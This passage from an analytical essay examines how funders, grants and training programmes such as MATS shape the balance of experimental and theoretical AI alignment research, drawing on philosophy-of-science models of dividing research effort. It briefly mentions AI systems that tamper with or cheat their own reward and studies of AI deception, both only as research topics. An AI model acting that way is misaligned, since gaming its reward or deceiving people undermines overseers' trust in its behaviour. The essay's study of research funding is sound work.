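The reviewers would also need to know what happened to applicants who weren't funded. The 41 shortlisted applicants AISI turned down could serve as a comparison group. If the rejected applicants publish similar alignment research anyway, the grants probably changed little. If most of them return to their old subjects while the winners don't, the money made a difference. The test would be imperfect, since AISI presumably funded the better proposals and some rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere. Myers dealt with the first problem by comparing proposals of equal quality, and AISI could do something similar with applicants who only just missed out.

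Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has tried to judge this for one earlier competition. It contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and reviewed the projects after they had been running for a year and a half (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The reviewer picked out four projects that seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed unlikely to have happened without the call and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had relatively low confidence in these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. The review is an informed opinion, but it comes from a funder with a stake in the programme and relies on guesses about what would have happened without it.

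A funder can also make relabelling harder from the start. AISI pays most grants monthly in arrears, and only after recipients report on agreed milestones. For Silverstein and Ganguli, a milestone might be a test of whether their optimiser can steer a model away from misaligned solutions. They would have less reason to run that test if they only wanted a better optimiser. But strict milestones also make it harder to follow an unexpected result, and the researchers Coburn interviewed often changed direction for good scientific reasons.

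### What funders can't control

Philanthropists have little direct say over much of the field. Arb Research estimates that hundreds of people work on models' behaviour at AI companies, and no foundation can reassign them. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, often try to influence the companies from outside through research, policy advocacy and lobbying, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

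Resolution's founders believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They have an interest in saying this because they compete with the companies for staff, though several have worked closely with company researchers. If they are right, foundations might do the most good by funding work that the companies neglect. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing to the Alignment Project. It said it wanted to support approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

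Companies also limit whom a foundation can hire. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer but won't match the equity leading AI companies give their staff. An engineer who cares mainly about money will probably stay at a company. A foundation can attract people who prefer its kind of work or want to be independent, so their interests affect its portfolio as much as its own priorities do.

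Grantees can turn down a grant, or accept it and then argue for a different project. Funders have often left them free to choose. Coefficient Giving started funding AI safety when the field was very small and short of talent, and it gave grantees a lot of flexibility to explore different approaches, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Some of the variety among today's agendas may therefore reflect those early grantees' preferences more than any funder's plan.

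Grantmakers outside Coefficient Giving are short of time too. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes three rounds of recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but there were plenty by 2024 and even more in 2025. He spent well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising ones, so he relied on rules of thumb. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the number of good applicants had grown faster than the capacity to assess them. Hurried assessors are also more likely to accept applicants' own descriptions of their work, which makes relabelling easier.

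Future safety funding is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave depended on two stock market listings. A foundation that doesn't know how much money it will have in two years will struggle to promise a mathematician enough security to give up tenure.

### Which approach works best?

The table puts the three approaches in order of speed. The figures measure different things, so they can't simply be compared down a column.

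| Approach | Speed | Cost | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund different people in the field | Six weeks to agree Resolution's grant | Pay and computing, plus the work people leave behind | Probably as long as their organisation has money |
| Recruit outside specialists | Almost seven months from the Alignment Project's opening to its awards | About £450,000 per project | Unknown |
| Pay researchers to change topic | Probably slowest, because they must learn a new subject | Roughly $4 million for a 30% change at the NIH | Effects faded after four to five years at the NIH |

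Only the NIH figures come from research designed to isolate the effect of funding, and they describe biomedical scientists. The times for Resolution and the Alignment Project are documented, but each comes from a single case and neither includes the time it takes to produce good research. The remaining entries are judgements.

Paying researchers to change topic is probably the least cost-effective way to change who works on what. Funding different people is likely to be cheapest when they are underused, for example because they lack computing power or a stable job. If they leave equally valuable work, the field can lose as much as it gains, even if the funder pays no more. Recruiting specialists looks like good value when someone can turn an alignment problem into one the specialists already know how to solve, but poor value when they would first need years of training.

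Funders' options are hardest to rank by how long their effects last. A new organisation seems more likely than a two-year grant to keep people on an agenda, whether they come from inside the field or outside it, but nobody has followed alignment grantees for long enough to know.

A funder in a hurry should therefore start with people who already want to do the work, but there may be too few of them. Resolution alone hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and will probably need more theorists than the dozen or so in the 2025 headcount. It can hire some people from AISI, Timaeus and similar groups, but a much larger theoretical effort would need mathematicians and computer scientists who don't work on alignment yet.

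## How far can training programmes change the supply of skills?

A funder who wants a hundred theorists and can find only a dozen might pay to train more. Newcomers who haven't specialised are easier to steer than established researchers.

Suppose a training programme is meant to turn mathematicians into alignment theorists. Mathematicians have to hear about it and apply, and reviewers have to recognise mathematical talent. The programme then has to teach them enough about alignment and find someone to supervise them on a theoretical problem. Finally, an organisation has to hire them to do theory. If none will, even very good graduates will probably take jobs running experiments or go back to mathematics.

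### Choosing people who are almost ready

MATS says it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks working full-time on a research project with one or more mentors. That is too short to turn a beginner into a researcher. In 2024, yams and colleagues wrote that the necessary skills usually take years to develop, so success depended heavily on choosing the right people. They found it more reliable to accept applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch.

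Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, later told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he still thought selection mattered more than training. He said MATS looks for people who can soon lead research rather than those it could improve the most. If one applicant's skill would rise from 9 to 10 during the programme and another's from 3 to 7, taking the second would add four times as much skill, but the first would still finish as the better researcher. Kidd prefers applicants like the first because strong researchers can soon supervise others, which lets the field take on more newcomers.

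How much MATS adds also depends on what its fellows would have done otherwise. In a survey that allowed more than one answer, 50% of the summer 2023 cohort said they might have done independent research that summer, 46% said they might have studied on their own, and 41% said they might have worked at a technology company. Someone who leaves a technology company to work on alignment adds to the field's supply of skills, while someone who was already doing alignment research may only become better at it.

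A 2026 analysis of MATS's application data shows which skills the selection process rewards. It is unsigned and may not be an official MATS publication, so its figures need some caution. Its section *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. For experimental work, language models gave each applicant a score based 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. Mathematics, one of the technical skills, counted for only 7% of the total score, while machine learning engineering counted for 17.5%.

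The score also depended on how relevant an applicant's research experience was to the work they were applying for. Directly relevant experience counted in full, but scores for experience in a distant field were multiplied by 0.6. A mathematician who earned 9 out of 10 for research in a distant field would therefore get 5.4, less than someone who earned 6 for directly relevant research. This is a sensible way to fill experimental posts, but it favours people with skills that alignment research already has.

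Mentors on different agendas seem to value different skills. According to the analysis's overview, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors in oversight and control favoured software engineering and soft skills. But applications were a poor guide to how well fellows would do. All the information in them together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in, but not how highly mentors later rated them. This may be partly because most of those admitted had done well on the test, so their scores differed little.

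MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This self-reported figure doesn't show how many would have entered these fields without MATS. In a 2025 survey answered by 123 alumni, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The respondents were volunteers, and probably more successful than the average graduate.

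The hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research learned much more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's recommendation, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS therefore helps its fellows partly by showing employers what they can do. This means a programme can increase the supply of theorists without teaching any mathematics, if it finds good ones whom employers had overlooked.

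### Why Iterators develop faster than Connectors

Iterators, the fast experimenters, have usually proven their ability in engineering or academic work. Research by yams and colleagues found that they could become useful fairly quickly if given a problem and a supportive community. They can contribute experiments while they are still learning, and each result helps them choose the next experiment. But an Iterator hired from outside the field may need six months or more of extra training.

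Connectors, who come up with new research directions, develop more slowly. They have to learn many competing ideas about how AI might become dangerous and what could prevent it, then test their own ideas in debate with experts. Those experts are short of time, and many work in offices or communities that newcomers can't easily enter. Some Connectors have theories about AI systems far more capable than today's, so they can't test them by experiment. They may produce very little for a long time.

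Connectors are also harder to identify than Iterators. Selectors can compare Iterators by their papers, their code and how quickly they finish a programming test. Most of the people interviewed in 2024 recommended assessing Connectors through long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. When asked whether his organisation could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people had bad ones.

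yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should favour Iterators, but give Connectors time and contact with experts without judging them too heavily on early results. That is difficult in a programme lasting a few months. Fellows have to submit a research plan halfway through, and this helps MATS decide who gets more funding. An experiment that is already producing results is easier to defend than a vague idea that might become important. At least one mentor has responded by choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, with little to show for it.

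Haimes worried that the field was training the equivalent of paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd replied that Iterators do much more than carry out instructions. To work with Neel Nanda on interpretability, for example, applicants must come up with their own hypotheses in a ten-hour test. Kidd also said that research group leaders tell him they already have more ideas than they can test.

Many of these people are founders, who may underestimate the need for anyone else's ideas. Kidd once asked Buck Shlegeris, a Connector who leads Redwood Research, how to produce more people like him. Shlegeris suggested such people read about game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. But Kidd said Shlegeris usually trains Iterators at MATS.

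### Programmes for different skills

Other programmes try to fill different gaps.

| Programme | Who it is for | What it mainly offers |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | People who can already program | Practice in the engineering needed for safety experiments |
| Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS | Researchers from other disciplines, such as neuroscience or physics | Help applying their expertise to AI safety |
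| Iliad | Mathematicians and other theorists | Mathematical work on alignment and contact with people who do it |
| GovAI fellowships | People who want to work on AI policy | A supervised policy research project |
| MATS | People almost ready to do research | A mentor, a project and a reference |

ARENA is probably the easiest of these to expand. Its students work through exercises with known answers, so one instructor can help many people at once. A researcher supervising original projects has to think about each one separately, and may not know whether a student's idea will work.

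Principles of Intelligence relies more on what people already know. A neuroscientist might apply methods from brain research to neural networks, which should take much less training than becoming a complexity theorist. Like the outside specialists that UK AISI funded, she still needs guidance from someone who understands both subjects. Iliad's students need such guidance too, but very few mathematicians understand alignment.

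A policy research fellowship can teach someone how to analyse a proposed law, but not necessarily how to get it passed. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed thought trainees would learn much more by working in a congressional office, government agency or think tank than by doing policy projects in isolation. Those placements also introduce trainees to people who might hire them.

MATS now covers many of these skills too. Its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, each divided into streams led by one or more mentors.

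| Track | Streams |
|---|---|
| Empirical | 37 |
| Policy and Governance | 12 |
| Biosecurity | 9 |
| Strategy and Forecasting | 7 |
| Founding and Field-Building | 7 |
| Theory | 6 |
| Systems Security | 4 |

Four of the six Theory streams are also listed as Empirical, so only the Alignment Research Center's stream and Richard Ngo's are purely theoretical. According to MATS, the Center wanted people with a strong background in mathematics for its autumn 2026 stream. Participants in that stream meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and probably spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning what those researchers do.

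### Mentors pass on their own agendas

A newcomer usually learns the agenda of whoever is free to supervise them. If 2% of mentors are theorists and every mentor takes the same number of students, 2% of the students will learn theory. Some of those students later become mentors, and the pattern repeats. Doubling the programme would double the number of new theorists, but they would still be only 2% of the newcomers.

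In summer 2023, 61% of MATS fellows told the programme that at least half of its value came from their mentor. Mentors can also influence where fellows go next. Those who work with Anthropic's mentors choose from a range of experimental safety projects, and often go on to jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

MATS can change this pattern by choosing a different mix of mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 would-be mentors applied, wanting 223 fellows between them. MATS had places for 80 and eventually accepted 77. Twelve advisers rated the mentors, mostly in their own areas of expertise. Six worked on interpretability but only one on agent foundations, so MATS had less expert advice on theory.

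MATS generally accepted mentors who scored at least 7 out of 10, then chose some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. In the table, "agency" includes agent foundations, research on cooperation between AI systems, and work on how AI could learn human values.

| Track | Would-be mentors | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
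| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 |

Interpretability had the most would-be mentors, but MATS accepted only 29% of them, compared with 61% in oversight and control. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS had said it wanted interpretability to dominate less. Agency accounted for 13% of fellows, although only 2% of technical staff in the 2025 headcount worked in agent foundations and theory. The categories aren't the same, but MATS was probably training a higher proportion of theorists than the field employed.

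Mentors have become even more eager to take part. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor for the summer programme and that MATS had rejected about 80% of them. MATS used some of its places to support less popular agendas. Kidd also called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, which seems odd when so many people want to mentor.

Kidd said that at least 100 of the rejected mentors were good enough, and that he had passed their names to other programmes. The field could have plenty of mentors for short fellowships but too few managers for the people who complete them, because mentoring a fellow is much less work than supervising an employee. MATS asks mentors to meet their fellows for at least an hour a week during a programme that lasts about three months, while an employer may have to supervise a junior researcher for years.

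### How many newcomers would have to be theorists?

Suppose a funder wants theory to make up 10% of the technical field in three years. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. The 2025 headcount had 620 technical FTEs, about 12 of them in agent foundations and theoretical research. If the field grew by 21% a year, after three years it would have

620 × 1.21³ ≈ 1,098 FTEs,

an increase of about 478. Theory would then need about 110 FTEs, or 98 more than it has now. As a share of the field's growth, that is

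98 / 478 ≈ 0.20,

or about one net entrant in five. Nobody already in the field would have to move. If only 2% of new entrants went into theory, as now, it would gain just 9 FTEs.

The calculation assumes that the field grows steadily and that everyone already in it stays on their current kind of work. The entrants are net of departures, so programmes would also have to replace any theorists who leave. Errors in the headcount have little effect on the result. If there were really 24 theorists among the 620, 18% of net entrants would have to be theorists instead of 20%. The growth rate has a larger effect because, at 10% a year, the field would have fewer new posts to fill, and about one in three would have to go to a theorist.

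Enough people probably want to try theoretical work. In summer 2026, 687 of MATS's applicants expressed interest in theory, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Mentors ranked 75 of them as people they might take, and 36 received offers. But applicants could choose several tracks. Only 19 of the 126 offers went to people who had not chosen the Empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 had also applied for experimental work. The figures don't show how many of the 687 could do original mathematics.

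Short fellowships could provide many of the necessary places. If each of MATS's six Theory streams took three fellows per cohort, with three cohorts a year, they would train 54 people a year. About 40 of them would remain if 75% stayed in the field. That would be enough if they all did theory, since the illustration calls for 27 new theorists in the first year, 32 in the second and 39 in the third. But most of the streams also offer experimental work. If half of those who stayed became experimenters, MATS would produce only about 60 theorists in three years, and other programmes would have to provide the other 38 needed.

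Supervising these people after their fellowships would be harder. If each needed two years of supervision, the original 12 theorists would be supervising about 59 newcomers by the end of the second year, or about five each. The problem would then ease as the first newcomers became able to supervise others. Mathematicians and computer scientists from outside the field could help in the meantime, if they knew enough about alignment. A slower start would also help, but then theory would take longer than three years to reach 10%.

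The new theorists would also need jobs, and even Resolution doesn't currently want people who need a lot of mentoring. A funder that pays to train a hundred theorists may therefore also have to pay their first employers to supervise them.

### Do the programmes train too many researchers?

Christopher Clay argued in 2025 that AI safety's entry programmes were built for researchers, even though the leaders he spoke to thought other skills were scarcer. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three for people who didn't want to do research, each of which accepted at most 2% of applicants. Clay spent about 30 hours looking into the subject, so he may have missed some programmes.

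Clay's argument relies on comparative advantage. Someone in the 94th percentile for research ability might be in the 99th for government or advocacy work, but a research fellowship would turn them away. An excellent researcher might get in and later end up in advocacy, their second-best skill. Clay thought hiring managers made this worse by treating a research fellowship as proof that an applicant cared about AI safety, so they might choose a former researcher for a management job over an experienced manager from a technology company.

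One person with a lot of hiring experience said he would also choose the former researcher. He had taught technical people to manage, but didn't think he could teach a manager enough about the research to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught mathematics to non-technical people at another organisation, all of whom dropped out.

If this is right, a programme might sensibly recruit researchers even when the field is short of managers, because teaching management to researchers is easier than teaching research to managers. The argument is strongest for jobs running technical teams and much weaker for jobs persuading legislators, which require knowledge of government that researchers usually lack.

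The same hiring expert questioned Clay's evidence of a shortage. Clay had relied partly on a survey in which leaders in effective altruism said they wanted people skilled in leadership, strategy and government policy. The expert said Clay was wrong to describe these as management and communications skills. There were already many efforts to train people in government policy, while few people knew how to train strategic leaders.

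The comments also suggested a reason for the shortage of places in operations (work such as finance, hiring and running events). A trainee's failed research mostly wastes their mentor's time, but a mistake with contracts or salaries may harm the whole organisation. Employers are therefore reluctant to let inexperienced people learn on the job.

Programmes have started to fill the gap. In autumn 2026, MATS ran its first track for founders and field-builders. Kidd told Haimes that the field still had no good way to train Amplifiers, the managers and communicators who make others more productive. But the field may not need to train many of them itself. yams and colleagues found that ordinary work experience teaches many of the necessary skills, and that organisations often successfully hire Amplifiers who know little about AI safety. Recruiting good managers and teaching them about the field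 may be quicker than building a long training programme.

### How long a cohort takes to become useful

Even a well-designed programme can't change the supply of skills quickly. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 programme closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme starts on 19 January 2027. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts received it. Those who get it will finish between October 2027 and April 2028, up to 20 months after they applied to the programme. Some will do useful work before then, but others will still need supervision afterwards.

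Employers also need time to judge trainees. Some people MATS Research interviewed said that three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but leave little time for research, so participants might learn less.

The wait is a particular problem for theory. In the illustration, theory reaches 10% of the field after three years, but only the people who joined in the first year would have finished their two years of supervision. Including the original 12, there would be 39 experienced theorists, or about 3.5% of the field.

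Iterators, who run experiments, become useful sooner than Connectors, but employers expect AI to reduce demand for junior Iterators. An Iterator who applied to MATS in September 2026 and finishes in April 2028 would be looking for work when that demand may be starting to fall. Connectors may be in greater demand by then, but a programme that starts training them now may not have many ready.

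## Is diversity that comes from who is available worth having?

If theory takes years to grow, most alignment researchers will keep running experiments for some time, whatever funders want. So a limited supply of skills does not always make a field more diverse, because it favors work that uses the skills people already have, and those may be narrow.

Suppose a field has 90 engineers and 10 mathematicians. As in the four-researcher example, each engineer produces 10 units on agenda A or 1 on B, and each mathematician produces 2 on A or 9 on B. The two agendas are equally promising, and each new person on either adds less than the last, because the value of an agenda's work is the square root of its units. For example, 100 units are worth 10, and 400 are worth only 20.

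| Researchers | On A | On B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 versatile people, producing 10 units on either agenda | 50 | 50 | 44.7 |
| 90 engineers and 10 mathematicians, divided equally | 50 | 50 | 33.8 |
| 90 engineers and 10 mathematicians, all on what they do best | 90 | 10 | 39.5 |

A funder who could choose everyone's skills would divide the field equally. With the people available, comparative advantage favors concentration. The best division is 90 to 10, and moving 40 engineers to B to increase diversity would lower the total by about 15%.

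Alignment may well be in this position, since only about 2% of the technical staff in the 2025 headcount worked on theory. Differences in skill probably keep far more people on experimental agendas than on unusual ones. The supply of researchers forces a fairly small amount of diversity on the field, represented in this example by the ten mathematicians. The question is whether having them on a different agenda benefits the field beyond the work they produce there.

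### Covering different assumptions

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that diversity is worth having because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like. She wanted research teams to start from different assumptions, such as how closely future systems will resemble current ones. Researchers who expect a close resemblance tend to test current systems, while those who don't tend to work from first principles or look for safer designs. Researchers also differ over whether to define a concept such as harm directly or have a system learn it from people, and over whether to study AI as a single agent or as many separate parts that can check one another.

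On this view, an agenda is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that other agendas leave out. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose research was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

How much a second agenda adds depends on whether it can succeed when the first fails. Suppose each of two agendas has a 20% chance of working. If their chances are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one works. But suppose both can work only if future systems resemble current ones. If there is a 25% chance of that, and each agenda would then have an independent 80% chance of working, each still has a 20% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is then only 24%, so the second agenda adds 4 percentage points instead of 16.

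Krakovna credited a Future of Life Institute grant programme with making the field more varied by encouraging people from different backgrounds to enter it. She co-founded the institute, so she was assessing her own organisation's work. According to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Krakovna hoped later funders would also aim for variety, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that are good enough. A lottery would stop assessors from favouring familiar kinds of work, but it can only pick from the people who apply, so if engineers submit nine in ten of the good proposals, they will win about nine in ten of the grants.

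Researchers with different backgrounds may still share assumptions. An economist and an engineer, for example, may both assume that future systems will be trained like today's, while two mathematicians may disagree about this.

### When a community should divide its efforts

Philosophers of science have worked out more exactly when a spread of approaches helps. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by building models through guesswork. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it, and they will never find the structure if only model-building can reveal it.

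Suppose there are N chemists and n of them use crystallography. Let p₁ be its chance of success with unlimited staff, p₂ the same for model-building, and k a measure of how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's chance of success is then

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n))),

and it is highest when

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

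If this gives a number larger than N, everyone should use crystallography. The table shows what happens when p₁ is 60%, p₂ is 20% and k is 0.1.

| Chemists | Best division | Chance with best division | Chance if all use crystallography |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 and 0 | 38% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 and 5 | 54% | 52% |
| 100 | 55 and 45 | 80% | 60% |

Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. If a field has too few people to make full use of even the better of two such methods, they should all work on that one. If it has enough people for both, it should divide them, and it loses a lot if it concentrates on one.

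Kitcher's chemists all have the same abilities. He listed differences in talent and interest among the things he had left out, and mentioned only briefly that retraining might be difficult. His model therefore supports having some spread, but doesn't show that the spread a field gets from its skills is the right one. If 2 of the 100 chemists can't do crystallography and build models instead, the chance of success rises from 60% to about 64%, well short of the 80% that the best division would give. If model-building needs 20 people to reach its full potential, the chance under Kitcher's other formula is less than 61%. A dozen alignment theorists divided among several agendas might likewise be too few on each to add much.

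Members of a community can also spread out across methods for selfish reasons. Suppose the chemists want a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of winning is then their method's chance of success divided by the number of people using that method. As crystallography gets crowded, some chemists will do better by switching to model building. In the example with 100 chemists, nobody has a reason to switch once 77 use crystallography and 23 build models. The community's chance of success is then 78%, almost as high as with the best division.

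If a method needs many people before it achieves anything, one person gains nothing by switching to it alone. Kitcher's remedy was for a laboratory head to switch and bring the whole laboratory along. Resolution's founders did something like this when they left their previous employers together, although many of them were already doing similar research.

Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argued that this is an especially good way to distribute researchers when a second success adds little, as when two teams find the same structure. In alignment, a second success might add a great deal. If one method catches some kinds of dangerous behaviour and another catches different kinds, developers would want both. That makes covering several approaches more valuable, but it also makes credit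 for being first a less reliable way to get researchers to cover them. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) adds that rewarding whoever is first discourages people from repeating studies to check them, and a safety field particularly needs those checks.

Other models support diversity less strongly than they first seemed to. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), simulated scientists search a landscape of possible research approaches. Mavericks stimulate followers to achieve more, and the model favours a mixture of the two in many areas of research. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson replied in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (2015) that deliberately looking for novelty need not be the best strategy, and that errors in the earlier work left the case for dividing labour unproven. Lu Hong and Scott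 Page have a well-known result in which varied groups of problem solvers can outperform groups of the best individuals. Grim et al. think this result is too weak to support conclusions such as one writer's claim that medicine should rely less on evidence-based methods.

People may also spread out without selfishness or differences in skill. The LessWrong post *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* objects that scientists who only wanted the truth would explore both options while the evidence for each was about equally strong. A neglected option might attract them because they could contribute something there that nobody else would. The more alignment researchers think this way, the less the field has to rely on people being unable to switch approaches to stay diverse.

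### Specialists as a reserve

A field may also need a skill that nobody expected. Hill and colleagues found that researchers tend to do worse when they move far from their earlier work, so specialists who already have the skill could serve as a reserve. When COVID-19 appeared, someone who had studied a related coronavirus could start on the new one almost immediately. Similarly, if AI companies suddenly needed a mathematical guarantee for some safety method, they could turn to people who had spent years on such proofs.

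Keeping this reserve sacrifices nothing when the specialist already works where she is most valuable, so the argument changes the funder's decision about the mathematician only when a unit of A is worth more than her threshold of 4.5 units of B. If a unit of A is worth 6 units of B, a year of her work is worth 9 units on B and would be worth 12 on A, so keeping her on B for five years gives up 15 units, ignoring the time she would lose by switching. Suppose having her ready in an emergency would be worth 60 units more than training someone else at the last minute. The funder should then keep her on B only if the chance of such an emergency within five years is above 25%.

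The second mathematician in reserve is probably worth less than the first, and the twentieth much less. So the argument supports keeping a few people on each of many subjects, but gives little reason to maintain a large agenda that has stopped producing useful results. Universities also keep a reserve of researchers at no cost to alignment funders. Complexity theorists will still be able to prove theorems if nobody pays them to work on alignment. In an emergency, the field would more likely be short of people who understand alignment well enough to tell them what to prove.

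A funder building a reserve on purpose would also look for skills that no alignment researcher has. Diversity forced by supply can't provide those.

### Does the mix reflect history or the problem?

The current mix of skills depends on which organisations hired first, what their founders had studied and whom those people then trained. Nobody designed it around what would make AI safe. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, studied how too many scientists can end up on one research programme. He noted that grant money determines which postdoctoral posts exist, though he thought even America's National Science Foundation had only a tiny fraction of the control an all-powerful planner would have. A large funder in a field as small as alignment may have more control. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argued that how researchers divide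 up depends on institutions inside and outside science, as well as on individuals responding to incentives.

If there are ten mathematicians because of past grants, their number is poor evidence that the problem needs ten. A funder who keeps paying for the existing mix because those people are available may be repeating an earlier funder's guess.

The best argument that it is worth having comes from Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists, who divide themselves well between methods for reasons that have little to do with the molecule they are studying. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* also describes scientists' unplanned responses to grants, prizes and prestige, which seem to help their communities succeed. So a mix that comes from history could still be good. But the chemists' incentives push them towards neglected methods, whereas mentors tend to train students in their own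 agendas. That favours whichever agenda is already large, so there is little reason to expect alignment's history to have produced the right division by chance.

### Do people choose problems that suit their tools?

Most models assume that scientists start with a problem and choose a method. *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* (2017) instead supposes that they have fixed skills and look for problems to solve. This seems closer to how many people enter alignment. A mathematician may choose the part of the problem that she can state as a theorem, even if the real difficulty is deciding what the theorem should say. An engineer may study a kind of deception that is easy to measure rather than a more dangerous kind that he can't produce in the laboratory.

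If many people do this, the field can look diverse while everyone avoids the same difficult question. Krakovna saw such gaps in 2017. Nearly all the work on AI systems that tamper with or cheat their own reward was abstract, and she believed experiments would help. On preventing harmful side effects, she wanted more abstract work on what counts as a side effect.

But researchers have good reason to use their own tools. The same 2017 essay argues that assuming scientists start from fixed skills better explains why they increasingly collaborate and why they move between fields. Someone with an unusual tool may find a solvable problem that others had missed, or join a team that lacks it. An important question is also a poor choice for someone who can't make progress on it. If solving the central problem is worth 100 and a researcher has a 1% chance of solving it, she does more good on a side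 problem worth 5 that she has a 50% chance of solving. To justify that choice, though, she has to show that the side problem is worth 5, not just that she is good at it.

### When should an agenda close?

A researcher whose agenda has stopped making progress may still have a comparative advantage in it, in the economist's sense, but that is a bad reason for a funder to pay for the work. If B turns out to be hopeless, the mathematician's 9 units there are worth nothing, so even her 2 units on A are worth more. If she won't move, the funder can give the money to somebody else.

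Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that anything that keeps scientists on different approaches can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. Ideally, the diversity is temporary, and a community tries several options for long enough to test them, then settles on the best. Diversity that comes from who is available is badly suited to this, because a theorist doesn't become an engineer when the evidence turns against her theory. Kitcher's prize-seekers, by contrast, would start to leave an approach as soon as their odds of winning changed.

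Kitcher's model of competing theories gives a rough idea of when to stop. Let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the leading theory and its rival are true, adding up to 1. Putting everyone on one theory yields u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. Dividing the field yields a smaller amount, u₂, if it settles which theory is right, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems once enough people are working on it. If the field has enough people to give both theories a proper try, dividing is better when

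p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

With p at 0.5 and u₂ at 80% of u₁, the field should divide if the odds are closer than 70 to 30 and concentrate if they are more lopsided. People who expect to have little time left may value immediate progress more, which raises u₁ relative to u₂, so they should concentrate at less lopsided odds.

Defenders of a struggling agenda can point to Kitcher's historical examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that continents couldn't move, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right. Kitcher also thought it was not a bad thing that the chemist Joseph Priestley wrongly persisted with phlogiston, a substance chemists had once believed burning things released. Neither case required more than a handful of people, so the examples are good reasons to let a few researchers continue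 after most have left, but not to keep funding an agenda at its old size.

### Would a funder have picked this spread?

A useful test is to imagine a funder with the same money and the same number of researchers, all equally good at every agenda. If that funder would still put about as many people on B, perhaps because B relies on a neglected assumption, the field gains from having them there. If the funder would instead put everyone on A, the current spread exists only because of which researchers happened to be available.

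Whether this diversity is worth having doesn't determine where today's researchers should work. If a unit of A is worth three units of B and returns are constant, the imaginary funder would put everyone on A, but the mathematician and the philosopher among the original four researchers should still stay on B. The question matters more when the mathematician retires. If the funder would have chosen to have someone on B, it should pay to train a successor. Otherwise, it should let the post end and recruit someone for A.

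People will disagree about what a free funder would choose, since they disagree about the agendas. Some facts can narrow the disagreement:

- **Assumptions.** Someone should be able to describe a plausible future in which this agenda works and the larger ones fail. A different method or a different academic department doesn't count if everything still depends on the same guess about future AI.
- **Route to use.** Its researchers should be able to name a result that would change what a developer or regulator does, and say what evidence would make them give up. An agenda that has missed several of its own targets needs a better defence than its researchers' lack of other options.
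- **Time to rebuild.** If the field could replace the specialists within a few months, it can let them go and hire again later. If it would take five years and the only people able to train successors would have left, keeping two or three of them is cheap insurance.
- **Size.** A group may be too small to get anywhere, in which case the funder should either enlarge it or treat it purely as a reserve.

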